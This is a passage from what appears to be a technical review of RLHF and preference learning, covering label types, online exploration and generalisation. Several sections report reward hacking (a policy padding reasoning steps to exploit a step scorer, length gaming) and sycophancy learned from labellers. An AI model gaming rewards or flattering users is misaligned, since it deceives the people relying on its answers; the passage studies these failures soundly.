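4. After a fixed number of labels, the trained policy becomes the new comparison policy, and the process repeats from step 2.

The proof rests on a link between win rates and rewards. Let $y^*$ be the best response to a prompt, $y$ the policy's response and $y'$ the comparison response. If $y$ scores at most 1 point more than $y'$, then

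$$r^*(y^*) - r^*(y) \;\le\; 20\,R_{\max}\,\big[P(y^* \succ y') - P(y \succ y')\big]$$

A policy with close to the best possible win rate then also has close to the best possible reward. The condition fails at first because the comparison policy is weak. But a policy that beats a weak comparison policy nearly as often as the best response does must be clearly better than it. Each replacement with such a policy therefore raises the comparison policy's reward by a roughly constant amount, and after about $R_{\max}$ replacements the condition holds.

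The resulting number of labels grows as $R_{\max}^7$, so doubling the reward range multiplies it by 128. This is still steep, but much less so than the factor $e^{4R_{\max}}$ in XPO's guarantee, which grows about 160,000 times when the range doubles from 3 to 6. These are upper bounds, so either algorithm may need fewer labels in practice. The main proof for SE-POPO assumes that win rates are a linear function of known features.

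The two papers give conflicting advice about where the second response should come from. XPO always takes it from the starting model, because Xie and colleagues show that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring when $\beta$ is small. Chen and colleagues object that the current policy soon wins nearly every comparison with the starting model, so the labels no longer provide information about how to improve. SE-POPO compromises by keeping the comparison policy fixed for a while, then replacing it with a more recent one.

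How much this matters depends on the reward range in real data. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers implies a reward gap of about 1.7 for a typical pair, and the exponential factor is small at that gap. The range is larger for tasks such as maths, because nearly everyone who can check the work prefers a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Fresh responses and better questions

Online algorithms get labels on the policy's current responses, and many also choose which of those responses get labeled. A few experiments vary only one of these two factors at a time.

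In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), agents performed poorly when all the labels came from the beginning of training, so it clearly mattered to label newer behaviour too. In the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball in play indefinitely, because the reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. The researchers also tested asking for the comparisons on which the predictions of three networks differed most, instead of choosing comparisons at random. This gave worse results on some tasks, so its benefit was uncertain.

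The experiments with SE-POPO suggest something similar. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B in three rounds, with new responses and new labels in each round. A reward model supplied the labels and also judged the responses to produce the win rates in the first two columns. The last column is from AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge and corrects for response length.

| Method | Win rate after round 1 | Win rate after round 3 | AlpacaEval 2 after round 3 |
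|---|---|---|---|
| DPO in rounds, no exploration term | 62.4% | 72.4% | 36.1% |
| XPO | 62.6% | 73.0% | 38.2% |
| SE-POPO | 62.5% | 73.3% | 40.1% |

Two more rounds raised the win rate of ordinary DPO by 10 points, and the exploration term in SE-POPO added 1 more. The 10 points came from extra labels and training as well as fresher responses, so they overstate the benefit of fresher responses alone. On AlpacaEval 2, the exploration term added 4 points. Chen and colleagues implemented a simplified version of the term, which also makes responses slightly longer.

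They also tested the choice of the second response directly, using DPO without an exploration term. When both responses came from the latest policy, the win rate against the starting model rose from 87.0% after round 2 to 91.2% after round 3. When the second came from the starting model, it rose from 86.8% to 89.4%. This fits the theory that one-sided comparisons teach less, but the difference is small. (The paper says that average rewards differ more. Its table gives the higher reward in round 3 to the method that the text describes as worse, probably because two entries are swapped.)

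In the Google DeepMind experiment, comparing online RLHF with information-directed exploration comes closest to isolating the effect of the choice of questions. Both methods use the current policy's responses, the same number of labels and the same rule for training the policy. Their reward models differ slightly in design, but Asghari and colleagues report that the more complex design didn't improve the other algorithms. They conclude that fresh responses and better questions each bring large gains. The tenfold figure includes both gains because it compares information-directed exploration with offline RLHF. According to their review, earlier work on active exploration reported gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

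This test favours active choice more than the 2017 test did. The newer ensemble has 100 networks instead of three, and it starts from a language model that already represents the meaning of the responses. Either difference could make disagreement among the networks a better guide to what the reward model still has to learn, but no experiment has separated their effects.

A developer can also choose comparisons from a fixed set of responses. Han and colleagues study the case in which the starting model writes all the responses before anyone labels them. Labelling responses costs more than generating them, so they suggest generating many responses to each prompt and labelling only the most useful pairs. Their method divides the labels among the pairs from all prompts together, so some prompts can get more labels than others.

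Their method chooses the pairs expected to improve the final policy most. For DPO, they prove matching upper and lower bounds on the policy's error, both of which depend on the chosen pairs only through the information matrix. A good set of pairs determines the weights most precisely in the directions that affect the policy's value. In experiments on synthetic problems, film reviews and Anthropic's preference data, their method consistently needed fewer labels than common selection rules.

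This approach loses the benefit of fresh responses but is easier to organise with human labellers. Han and colleagues point out that developers often assemble comparisons in advance and send them out in batches. The online algorithms in the Google DeepMind experiment need new labels after every 64 comparisons, which means more than 3,000 times over 200,000 prompts. A simulator provides labels immediately, but with human labellers, training would have to wait for each batch or continue with a slightly outdated policy.

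## Feedback that says more than which answer is better

Besides choosing comparisons well, a developer can ask people for a different kind of feedback, such as a score, a marked mistake or a written comment. Most of these can carry more than 1 bit, but much of the excess is often noise.

### Thumbs up or thumbs down

The simplest alternative is to mark a single answer as good or bad. This label has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit, the same maximum as a comparison, but the person reads only one answer.

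The amount of information in a label depends on the labeller's standard. Suppose, as before, that a learner knows the scores of A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 0 and −1 but not which answer has which score. A labeller gives a thumbs-up with probability $\sigma(\text{score} - b)$, where $b$ is the labeller's standard. At $b = 0.5$, half of all labels are positive, and one label gives 0.18 bit about the order of the answers, half of the 0.36 bit from a comparison. A lenient labeller with $b = -3$ approves of 95% of answers, and each label gives only 0.03 bit.

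Thumbs labels can also show that neither answer to a prompt is good enough, because a rater can give both a thumbs-down. A comparison would only show which one is less bad.

DPO needs pairs, so it can't use these labels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a loss that can. They named it Kahneman-Tversky optimisation after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In the notation used for DPO, the loss on one answer is

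$$\lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\ell_{\pi_\theta} - z_0)\big)\big] \;\text{ for a thumbs-up}, \qquad \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \ell_{\pi_\theta})\big)\big] \;\text{ for a thumbs-down}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. Training moves the log-ratios of good answers above $z_0$ and those of bad answers below it. If raising a good answer's probability also changes the probabilities of many other answers, $z_0$ rises too and the loss barely improves. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for an imbalance between good and bad labels.

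DPO makes its largest updates on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, while KTO makes its largest updates on answers near the reference point and barely updates on an answer whose label strongly contradicts the policy. This helps if the label is a mistake, but loses information if the label is right. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to work better when preference labels are clean and consistent, and KTO when they are noisy or contradictory.

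The KTO paper tests the method by splitting preference pairs from UltraFeedback, counting each preferred answer as good and each rejected one as bad. It then trains a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B on these labels and measures the model's accuracy on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| DPO on pairs | 40.0% | 44.1% |
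| KTO on both answers of each pair | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO on one answer per prompt | 50.0% | 49.9% |

Splitting a pair into two labelled answers can't add information about what people want, so KTO's lead must come from using the labels and texts differently. On another dataset, KTO was trained on one answer per prompt, which gave it 72% less data than DPO. It still won 63.1% of comparisons with reference answers, against 60.0% for DPO, though the difference is within the margin of error.

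These experiments don't show how well KTO learns from real clicks, because every "good" answer had won a comparison with another answer to the same prompt, while real users apply different standards. Later work extends the loss to smaller units. *Step-KTO* (2025) adds good-or-bad labels for individual reasoning steps, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the results of running individual functions in a program.

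### Ratings

A rating on a five-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits, and one on a seven-point scale up to 2.8. In practice, the extra levels may add little. Suppose the labeller in the running example rates answers from 1 to 5, with the same noise as before and boundaries between ratings at scores of −1, 0, 1 and 2. The rating has an entropy of 2.31 bits, but 2.07 of those are noise. The remaining 0.24 bit is only a third more than a thumbs label gives, because the finer scale doesn't make the labeller's impression any more reliable.

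People also use rating scales differently. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for answers by Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. About 80% of the answers received more than 4. On average, one annotator's rating differed by 1.08 points from the rounded average of three others. If one person's 5 means the same as another's 7, the difference between their ratings doesn't reflect a difference in the answers. Comparisons avoid this problem because the same person judges both answers.

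Bansal and colleagues also converted ratings into comparisons, with the higher-rated answer as the winner, and checked them against direct human comparisons of the same 500 pairs. The two formats disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs, mostly because one produced a tie and the other did not. They produced opposite winners on only 14.2% of the pairs.

Much of this inconsistency may be ordinary noise. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between people, they gave half credit if only one judgement was a tie. By that measure, agreement between one person's comparison and the majority view of three others was 62.7%. Applying the same rule to ratings and comparisons gives 63.1%, so the two formats agreed about as well as people did within one format. The format may still have had some effect, since annotators' explanations showed that they sometimes emphasized different qualities in the two tasks.

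A reward model can learn from ratings through regression. Bansal and colleagues rescaled each rating to a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and minimised

$$\big(\sigma(r_\phi(x,y)) - a\big)^2$$

The researchers trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on comparisons from the same model. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers by Alpaca-7B, and people judged the chosen answers against answers from an OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca-7B's win rate.

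| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating them | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Training on comparisons had a clear advantage only when people also evaluated the answers by comparing them. It also used nearly twice as many labels (46,500 versus 24,600), which cost $600 instead of $150. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a comparison is worth more than a rating for the same effort.

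### Strength of preference

A labeller who chooses between two answers can also say whether the winner is slightly or clearly better. This gives four possible outcomes, so the label carries up to 2 bits. The strength rating contains some information, since *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people repeated their strong choices more often than their weak ones.

It is hard to turn the strength into a number, because "clearly better" may mean different things to different people. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid this by using only the order of the strengths, usually within one person's labels. The method sorts a group of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest. If $s_j$ is the reward model's gap between the preferred and rejected answers in comparison $j$, training maximises

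$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{s_i}}$$

This is the Plackett-Luce model again, but it ranks comparisons instead of answers. The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last, so training also pushes the real gaps to be positive. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to $\sigma(s_1)$, the usual Bradley-Terry probability.

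Kaufmann and colleagues tested several signs of how strongly people prefer one answer, using MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. They measured the reward models on RewardBench 2, a test with unfamiliar data, and averaged the scores over 30 training runs. Sorting pairs by how many annotators agreed raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over standard training. It also matched the standard result with about 30% fewer pairs. Sorting by how strong annotators said their preferences were added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

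The gain was small partly because two comparisons with the same reported strength can't be put in order, and one of the two labels was more common, which made such ties more frequent. Annotators' reports of preference strength are also noisy. Whitfill and Slocum had found larger gains in one experiment when they asked people for prices, which distinguish many more levels.

Some of the benefit of such methods may be unrelated to preference strength. On held-out MultiPref data, even a random order gave better results than standard training for the same number of passes through the data, apparently because the new loss reduced overfitting. On RewardBench 2, only informative strengths helped.

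The 30% saving applies to pairs that already have four labels each. We can't tell from the experiment whether four labels on one pair are more useful than one label on each of four pairs.

### How long a choice takes

People tend to choose faster when one option is much better, so the time they take may show how strong their preference is. Software can record this time without asking the labeller to do extra work. Response time doesn't have a fixed number of levels, so there is no simple maximum for how much information it gives. The amount depends on how noisy the times are.

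Psychologists often describe such choices with a drift-diffusion model. Evidence for one answer builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap $d$, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one answer or the other. With thresholds at $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, the chance of each choice is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. The average decision time is

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{\tanh(d/2)}{2d}$$

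in the model's units of time, and it approaches 0.25 as the gap approaches zero.

In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) designed a loss that combines choices with response times and derived the accuracy of the resulting estimates. For repeated comparisons of one pair, their result implies a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n\,\mathbb{E}[T]}$ for the estimated gap, compared with $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$ for choices alone.

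| True gap | Average decision time, compared with equal answers | Labels for a standard error of 0.5, choices only | Labels for the same error, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 92% | 20 | 17 |
| 3 | 60% | 89 | 27 |
| 6 | 33% | about 1,600 | 48 |

When a labeler values one answer much more than the other, their choices indicate the size of the gap only through rare mistakes. Labelers also decide faster as the gap grows, so if decision times are recorded, every label helps to estimate it.

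Response times could also help reward models account for differences between people. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies reward models that adapt to a new person from a few examples of that person's choices. It proves that these models can't adapt to every possible person from choices alone, and that adding response times removes this limitation if people follow the drift-diffusion model.

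These results depend on measuring decision times accurately. The recorded time also includes reading, which depends on the length and difficulty of the text. Sawarni and colleagues simulated all the response times in their experiments with the drift-diffusion model. With simulated times, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons as standard training, but it did poorly with the real times in MultiPref. The MultiPref annotators had also explained their choices and answered other questions, which may have hidden the connection between response time and strength of preference. Response times may therefore work better for quick choices between images than for choices between long written answers.

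### Marking where an answer goes wrong

An answer may have a correct introduction, a false date and an irrelevant ending. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) points out that people struggle to compare the overall quality of long answers with different kinds of errors. It proposes that they mark which part is wrong and what kind of error it is. If an answer has 20 sentences and at most one error, which can be of three kinds, this label has 61 possible values (20 × 3, plus one for no error) and carries up to 5.9 bits.

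People can check a mathematical solution one step at a time. Marking the first error in a ten-step solution, or reporting that there is none, gives at most 3.5 bits, and less if some outcomes are more likely than others. If half the solutions are correct and the first error in the rest is equally likely to be in any step, the label has an entropy of 2.7 bits. One of those bits is whether the solution is correct. If an automatic check of the final answer can supply that bit, the person adds the other 1.7 bits by finding the error.

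A process reward model learns from these labels to estimate whether each step is correct, given the problem and the earlier steps. An outcome reward model estimates only whether the final answer is correct. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes both types and notes that labels for individual steps are hard to obtain.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two kinds of training directly. The researchers used a small model to generate between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and labelled the same solutions in three ways. In one version, a large process reward model judged every step. In another, it judged only the whole solution. In the third, a program checked the final answer.

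Reward models trained on step labels did significantly better at every amount of data than those trained on whole-solution labels, whether the large model judged the solution or only the final answer was checked. The large model's judgments worked better than final-answer checks, which pass solutions that reach the right number by faulty reasoning. According to *TextualVerifier* (2025), a process reward model from this work reached 78.2% accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems.

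The comparison isolates the value of step labels well because nothing else differed between the versions. But a model supplied the labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much human labels help relative to the time they take. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human step labels as reliable but expensive and hard to scale.

### Step labels without people

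Researchers have since tried to avoid that cost by generating step labels automatically, but the resulting reward models have limits. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that existing process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that they did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a process reward model inherits errors from its labels, and that a policy trained on its scores can exploit those errors.

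In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course report, Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with GRPO and varied only the reward. Before training, the model solved 37.5% of the test problems.

| Reward | Signals per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | One | 52% at the end |
| Automatic score for each step | One per step | 48% at the peak, then about 0% |
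| Score from a larger teacher model | One per token | 43% at the end |

The algorithm added up the scores of the remaining steps, so a response with more steps could get a higher total. The step scorer also had no access to the correct answer. The policy learned to keep adding plausible steps until it reached the length limit without giving an answer. Training with the teacher stayed stable although it used even more signals, so the collapse came from how the step scores were built and added up. The least detailed reward gave the best final accuracy, probably because it was the only one that directly measured whether the answer was right.

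This experiment used one small model and an automatic step scorer, and a different way of adding up the scores might have prevented the collapse. The result doesn't contradict *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which used step labels to train a reward model but didn't train a policy against that model's scores in that comparison. A scorer can judge existing solutions well and still have flaws that a policy can exploit when trained against it.

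Some recent work obtains judgements about individual steps in a solution from outcome labels alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trains a model to reason about a solution and then predict whether it is correct, with a reward that depends only on the prediction. Reasoning that finds the faulty step is more likely to lead to the right prediction, so training also improves the model's ability to check steps.

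Labels that show where an error occurs are still useful for tasks without a simple final answer. *BioPRM* (2026) provides a dataset and a model for checking laboratory protocols in biology. The model evaluates each step and the protocol as a whole, and predicts the type of error.

### Written critiques and corrections

A written comment can carry more information than any of the labels above because there are so many possible comments, but much of that information is about wording. Suppose the reader of a 12-sentence condolence letter writes, "The joke in the second sentence is out of place, so leave it out." At roughly 1 bit per token, the comment contains about 15 bits. If the developer needs to know only which sentence is wrong and which of eight common problems it has, 6.6 bits are enough. A differently worded comment, such as "Please cut the joke in sentence two", would have been just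 as useful.

The comment may also explain why the reader disliked the letter. A single comparison doesn't show the reason, so the developer would have to work it out from many comparisons.

A person can correct the answer instead of describing the problem. The developer can then fine-tune the model on the corrected version, or give DPO the correction as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. If the two differ in only one sentence, most of the contrast comes from that sentence and the text that depends on it. An ordinary pair of answers differs in many ways, most of which may have nothing to do with the labeller's choice. But corrections take more work. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

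Reward models and GRPO expect numbers, so they can't use a comment directly. Self-distillation offers a way to train on the text itself. The model writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and someone supplies a comment $f$. The same model then acts as its own teacher by assessing each token again with the comment in its context. The score for token $y_t$ is

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

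Suppose the model gave the start of the joke a probability of 20% without the comment and 0.5% with it. The score is then −3.7, and training makes the joke less likely. Tokens that the comment doesn't affect get scores near zero. After training, the policy should write more as it would after reading the comment, even when the comment isn't there.

This produces a score for every token, as distillation from a stronger teacher does. A longer response therefore gets more scores, but the comment doesn't become more informative, because all the scores come from the comment and the model.

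The method also depends on how well the model understands the comment. A weak model may not be able to work out what to change from a comment such as "too cold", and the scores will then be small or misleading. Even a good comment can lead to irrelevant changes in style, the problem nrehiew describes. If the comment is wrong, the model may learn the error in detail.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* concerns text that programs generate, such as error messages. This text is quick to produce and usually describes what went wrong accurately, so success with it wouldn't guarantee similar results with human comments, which take time to write and may contradict one another.

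### What labellers' time provides

If labellers spend most of their time reading, the number of answers they read is a rough measure of labelling time. The running example allows a direct comparison because the target is always the order of A, B, C and D. The figures are based on the assumption that every judgement follows the logistic or Plackett-Luce noise model described earlier.

| Feedback | Most it could carry | Bits about the order | Answers read | Bits per answer read |
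|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Comparison | 1 | 0.36 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Five-point rating | 2.3 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Ranking of all four | 4.6 | 1.4 | 4 | 0.35 |

Ranking does best because the labeller reads each answer once and uses it in several comparisons. It may lose some of this advantage if putting four answers in order takes much longer than reading them. The figures for thumbs labels and ratings assume that the labeller's standard is known. If standards vary from person to person, these two types of feedback give less information, but comparisons and rankings are unaffected.

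Measured labelling times show more directly whether asking for strength of preference is worthwhile. Whitfill and Slocum report that their labellers took at most about 10% longer to name a price than to choose between answers. If a choice provides 0.36 bit, a price would have to provide about 0.4 bit to justify the extra time. Their first experiment suggests that it can, at least when labellers judge carefully and the trade-offs between prompts matter.

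Step labels and critiques are harder to compare in this way because they have different targets. An hour of finding errors in proofs may yield more bits than an hour of comparing letters, but none of those bits show which letter people prefer. If a program can check the task, the developer also has to count only the information the person adds to the program's result. In the ten-step example, the person added 1.7 bits by reading a whole solution closely enough to find its first mistake.

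## How the amount and type of feedback affect generalisation

Generalisation is how well trained behaviour holds on inputs that received no feedback. More feedback usually helps with new prompts of the same kind, such as another school maths problem for a model trained on school maths. In new kinds of situation, such as a card game with changed rules, it matters more which cases the feedback covered and what the model could already do.

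### New prompts of the same kind

A model can do better on its training examples than on new ones because it has partly memorised them. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, prove a limit on this gap. Let $D$ be a dataset of $n$ examples, drawn independently from one distribution, and let $W$ be the trained weights. If the loss on every example lies between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the loss on new examples and the loss on the training examples is at most

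$$\sqrt{\frac{I(D;W)}{2n}}$$

with the mutual information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A model that absorbs 1 bit per example has a limit of 0.59, and one that absorbs 0.01 bit per example has a limit of 0.06. Above 2.9 bits per example, the limit exceeds 1, the largest gap possible, and guarantees nothing.

$I(D;W)$ counts information about whole examples, including the prompts and responses, so the 1-bit ceiling on a preference label doesn't keep a model below 0.59. For DPO, which trains on the texts directly, this information can be hundreds of bits per pair. Reinforcement learning can also leave traces of its prompts and responses in the weights. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes the extreme case, where the mutual information is infinite because the data and weights are continuous and the algorithm computes the weights without randomness.

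The theorem does give a useful limit for the 13-parameter model that Morris and colleagues trained on school maths. Its weights could hold at most about 211 bits (146 nats) from training, however many attempts it made. With 7,500 training problems, this means the model's expected accuracy on new problems of the same kind is at most 10 percentage points below its accuracy on the training problems.

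A model with a small generalisation gap can still perform badly. An untrained model, for example, has no gap because it has learned nothing from the training data. Xu and Raginsky write the loss on new examples as the training loss plus the gap, and point out that algorithms generally can't minimise both at once.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study the whole RLHF pipeline, assuming the reward is a weighted sum of features. If the training data cover those features well, their upper bound on the generalisation gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the amount of training data, so halving the bound takes four times as much data.

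These results assume that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) extends a guarantee to a different distribution, but only if the training prompts cover the new ones well. Suppose medical questions make up 1% of the training prompts, and the model fails on all of them but on no others. If 20% of users' prompts are medical, the model fails on 20% of users' prompts.

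### Labels that fit more than one rule

Suppose the preferred answer in every labelled pair is both correct and longer. The labels then fit the rules "prefer the correct answer" and "prefer the longer answer" equally well. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination.

A small reward model shows why more labels of this kind don't help. Describe each answer by two numbers, one for whether it is correct and one for whether it is long (1 for yes, 0 for no), and let the score be

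$$r = w_c \cdot \text{correct} + w_l \cdot \text{long}$$

The better answer always scores 1 higher on both numbers, so the labels depend only on the sum of the weights, $w_c + w_l$. If people pick the better answer 84% of the time, the estimated sum is about 1.66. Weights of 1.66 and 0, 0 and 1.66, or 0.83 each fit the labels equally well. The labels therefore provide zero Fisher information about the difference $w_c - w_l$, whether the developer has 50 or 50,000 of them.

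The label on a pair in which the shorter answer is correct depends on exactly this difference. If people care only about correctness, about 30 labels on such pairs are enough to estimate it with a standard error of 0.5.

Testing the reward model on held-out pairs may not reveal the problem, because those pairs usually contain the same coincidence. The problem appears when the policy trains on the scores. If length and correctness each have a weight of 0.83, a long wrong answer scores as much as a short correct one. A policy that can't solve a problem can then still raise its score by writing more, which is one way over-optimisation begins.

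Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which can make this worse. Length is easier to measure than mathematical correctness, so a network may learn to judge solutions by their length even though both rules fit the feedback.

Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, can arise in the same way if the agreeable answers in the data are also the correct ones, or because labellers prefer agreement. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound may rate an encouraging answer above one that points out a serious flaw. The dataset then contains pairs that distinguish agreeable answers from correct ones, but the labels favour the agreeable ones, and more labels from the same people reinforce the reward model's mistake. Similarly, OpenAI's 2019 summarisation models learned to copy sentences because labellers preferred copied text. In such cases, developers have to change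 the labelling, for example by giving labellers better instructions or the facts they need to spot flaws.

### RLHF on unfamiliar tasks

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made an early comparison of how training methods cope with unfamiliar inputs. They used three versions of LLaMA 7B, a small model that is old by now:

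- a supervised version, fine-tuned on example answers
- an RLHF version, which started from the supervised one and trained with PPO
- a best-of-16 version, which selected from the supervised model's answers

The summarisation models were trained on about 120,000 Reddit posts, and their reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons. The summarisation models were then tested on news articles. The instruction-following models were tested on two new test sets, AlpacaEval and a harder set of requests with several steps that often build on each other. GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer.

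RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on every test set. Since it was already better on familiar inputs, Kirk and colleagues also measured how far each version's win rate fell on unfamiliar ones. The drop was similar for all versions on news articles and AlpacaEval, although RLHF gained about 3.5 points on the supervised model in direct comparisons on AlpacaEval. RLHF held up clearly better only on the multi-step requests.

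Best-of-16 used the preference labels without reinforcement learning, which helps show where the advantage came from. It produced better summaries than RLHF, so the reward model alone was enough to improve the summaries. The reward model also transferred well, predicting 75.8% of human choices between Reddit summaries and 71.6% between news summaries, where people agree less with each other. RLHF did better than best-of-16 at following instructions, and Kirk and colleagues didn't investigate why.

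RLHF models tend to write longer outputs than other models. This could result from a learned bias towards length or from a justified preference for more thorough answers. A test that corrects for length can help separate the two.

RLHF also made the summaries less varied. Each model wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs. With RLHF, summaries of the same text were much more alike in wording and meaning, though they contradicted one another no less often. Even summaries of different texts became slightly more alike.

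*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives a loss of variety from the objective that RLHF and DPO share. If a share $p(y)$ of people prefer answer $y$ when there are two to choose from, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; p(y)^{1/\beta}$$

With equal starting probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that 60% of people prefer makes up 98% of the policy's output, and the answer the other 40% prefer makes up only 2%. Less variety can also hurt performance on hard problems, where a model may need several different attempts to find a solution.

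According to this formula, a larger $\beta$ should preserve more variety. But when Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty, both the quality of the summaries and the variety for a given input fell. The formula describes the exact optimum, so their trained policies evidently differed from it.

### When the rules change after training

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning), Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could follow a rule they hadn't trained on. In their card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into an expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". The prompt always stated the current rule.

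The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on example answers, then continued with either reinforcement learning or more supervised training. The table shows accuracy under the new rule, measured per game for the cards and per step for navigation.

| Task | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After more supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
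| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably happened because the model kept answering with compass directions when the prompt required left and right, not because it lost the ability to find its way. Its training examples fitted both "use the directions listed in the prompt" and "use compass directions", and it learned the second rule instead of the first.

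The training signal wasn't the only difference in the comparison. During reinforcement learning, a checking program also returned written messages, and the model could revise its answer several times. The number of bits in the rewards therefore can't explain the result by itself.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes most of the supervised models' failure to training prompts that never changed. Varying the instructions during training taught supervised models to follow new ones, and adding worked reasoning to the examples helped them with harder problems. With both changes, supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tasks. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the supervised data to narrow the gap for models that process images and text.

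Varied prompts work here like pairs with a short correct answer in preference data, because the wrong rule no longer fits all the examples. However, the models in Chu and colleagues' experiment also practised with only one rule during reinforcement learning and still improved under the other.

### Staying close to the starting model

One likely reason is that reinforcement learning changes the model less. A pretrained model already tends to read the rule in its prompt, and reinforcing its own successful attempts preserves that tendency. Training on answers from other sources can overwrite it.

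Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a similar pattern in what models forget. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and using software tools, either by supervised training on examples or by reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards, and then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and hardly changed the benchmark scores. Supervised training reached similar accuracy on the new task but damaged other abilities, especially when the new task was maths.

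How much the model forgot depended on how far the policy had moved from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this shift as the KL divergence between the two, using only prompts from the new task. This divergence predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.71 in the language models and 0.96 in a much smaller network.

The small network had to classify images of handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Many policies were therefore perfect, and the researchers could calculate which was closest to the starting network. Supervised training on that policy's answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on data from a model trained with reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning itself. So the training method affected forgetting through the policy it led to.

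A simple example shows why reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to where it started. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method in 45% of its attempts, by another in 5%, and fails in the other 50%. If training removes the failures and keeps the proportions of the successes, the model will use the first method 90% of the time and the second 10%, a divergence of 1 bit from the starting model. Training it to imitate a teacher who always uses the rarer method would also produce perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of 4.3 bits.

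Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with pass-or-fail rewards finds the successful policy with the smallest divergence of this kind. The proof averages the divergence over the trained policy's answers. In the digit experiment, the divergence averaged over the starting model's answers instead predicted forgetting slightly better ($R^2$ of 0.96 against 0.93).

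Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning uses the policy's own responses and makes failed responses less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to separate these two differences.

| Source of the responses | Learns only from correct answers | Learns from correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | Reinforcement of successes only: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
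| Outside sources | Supervised fine-tuning: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

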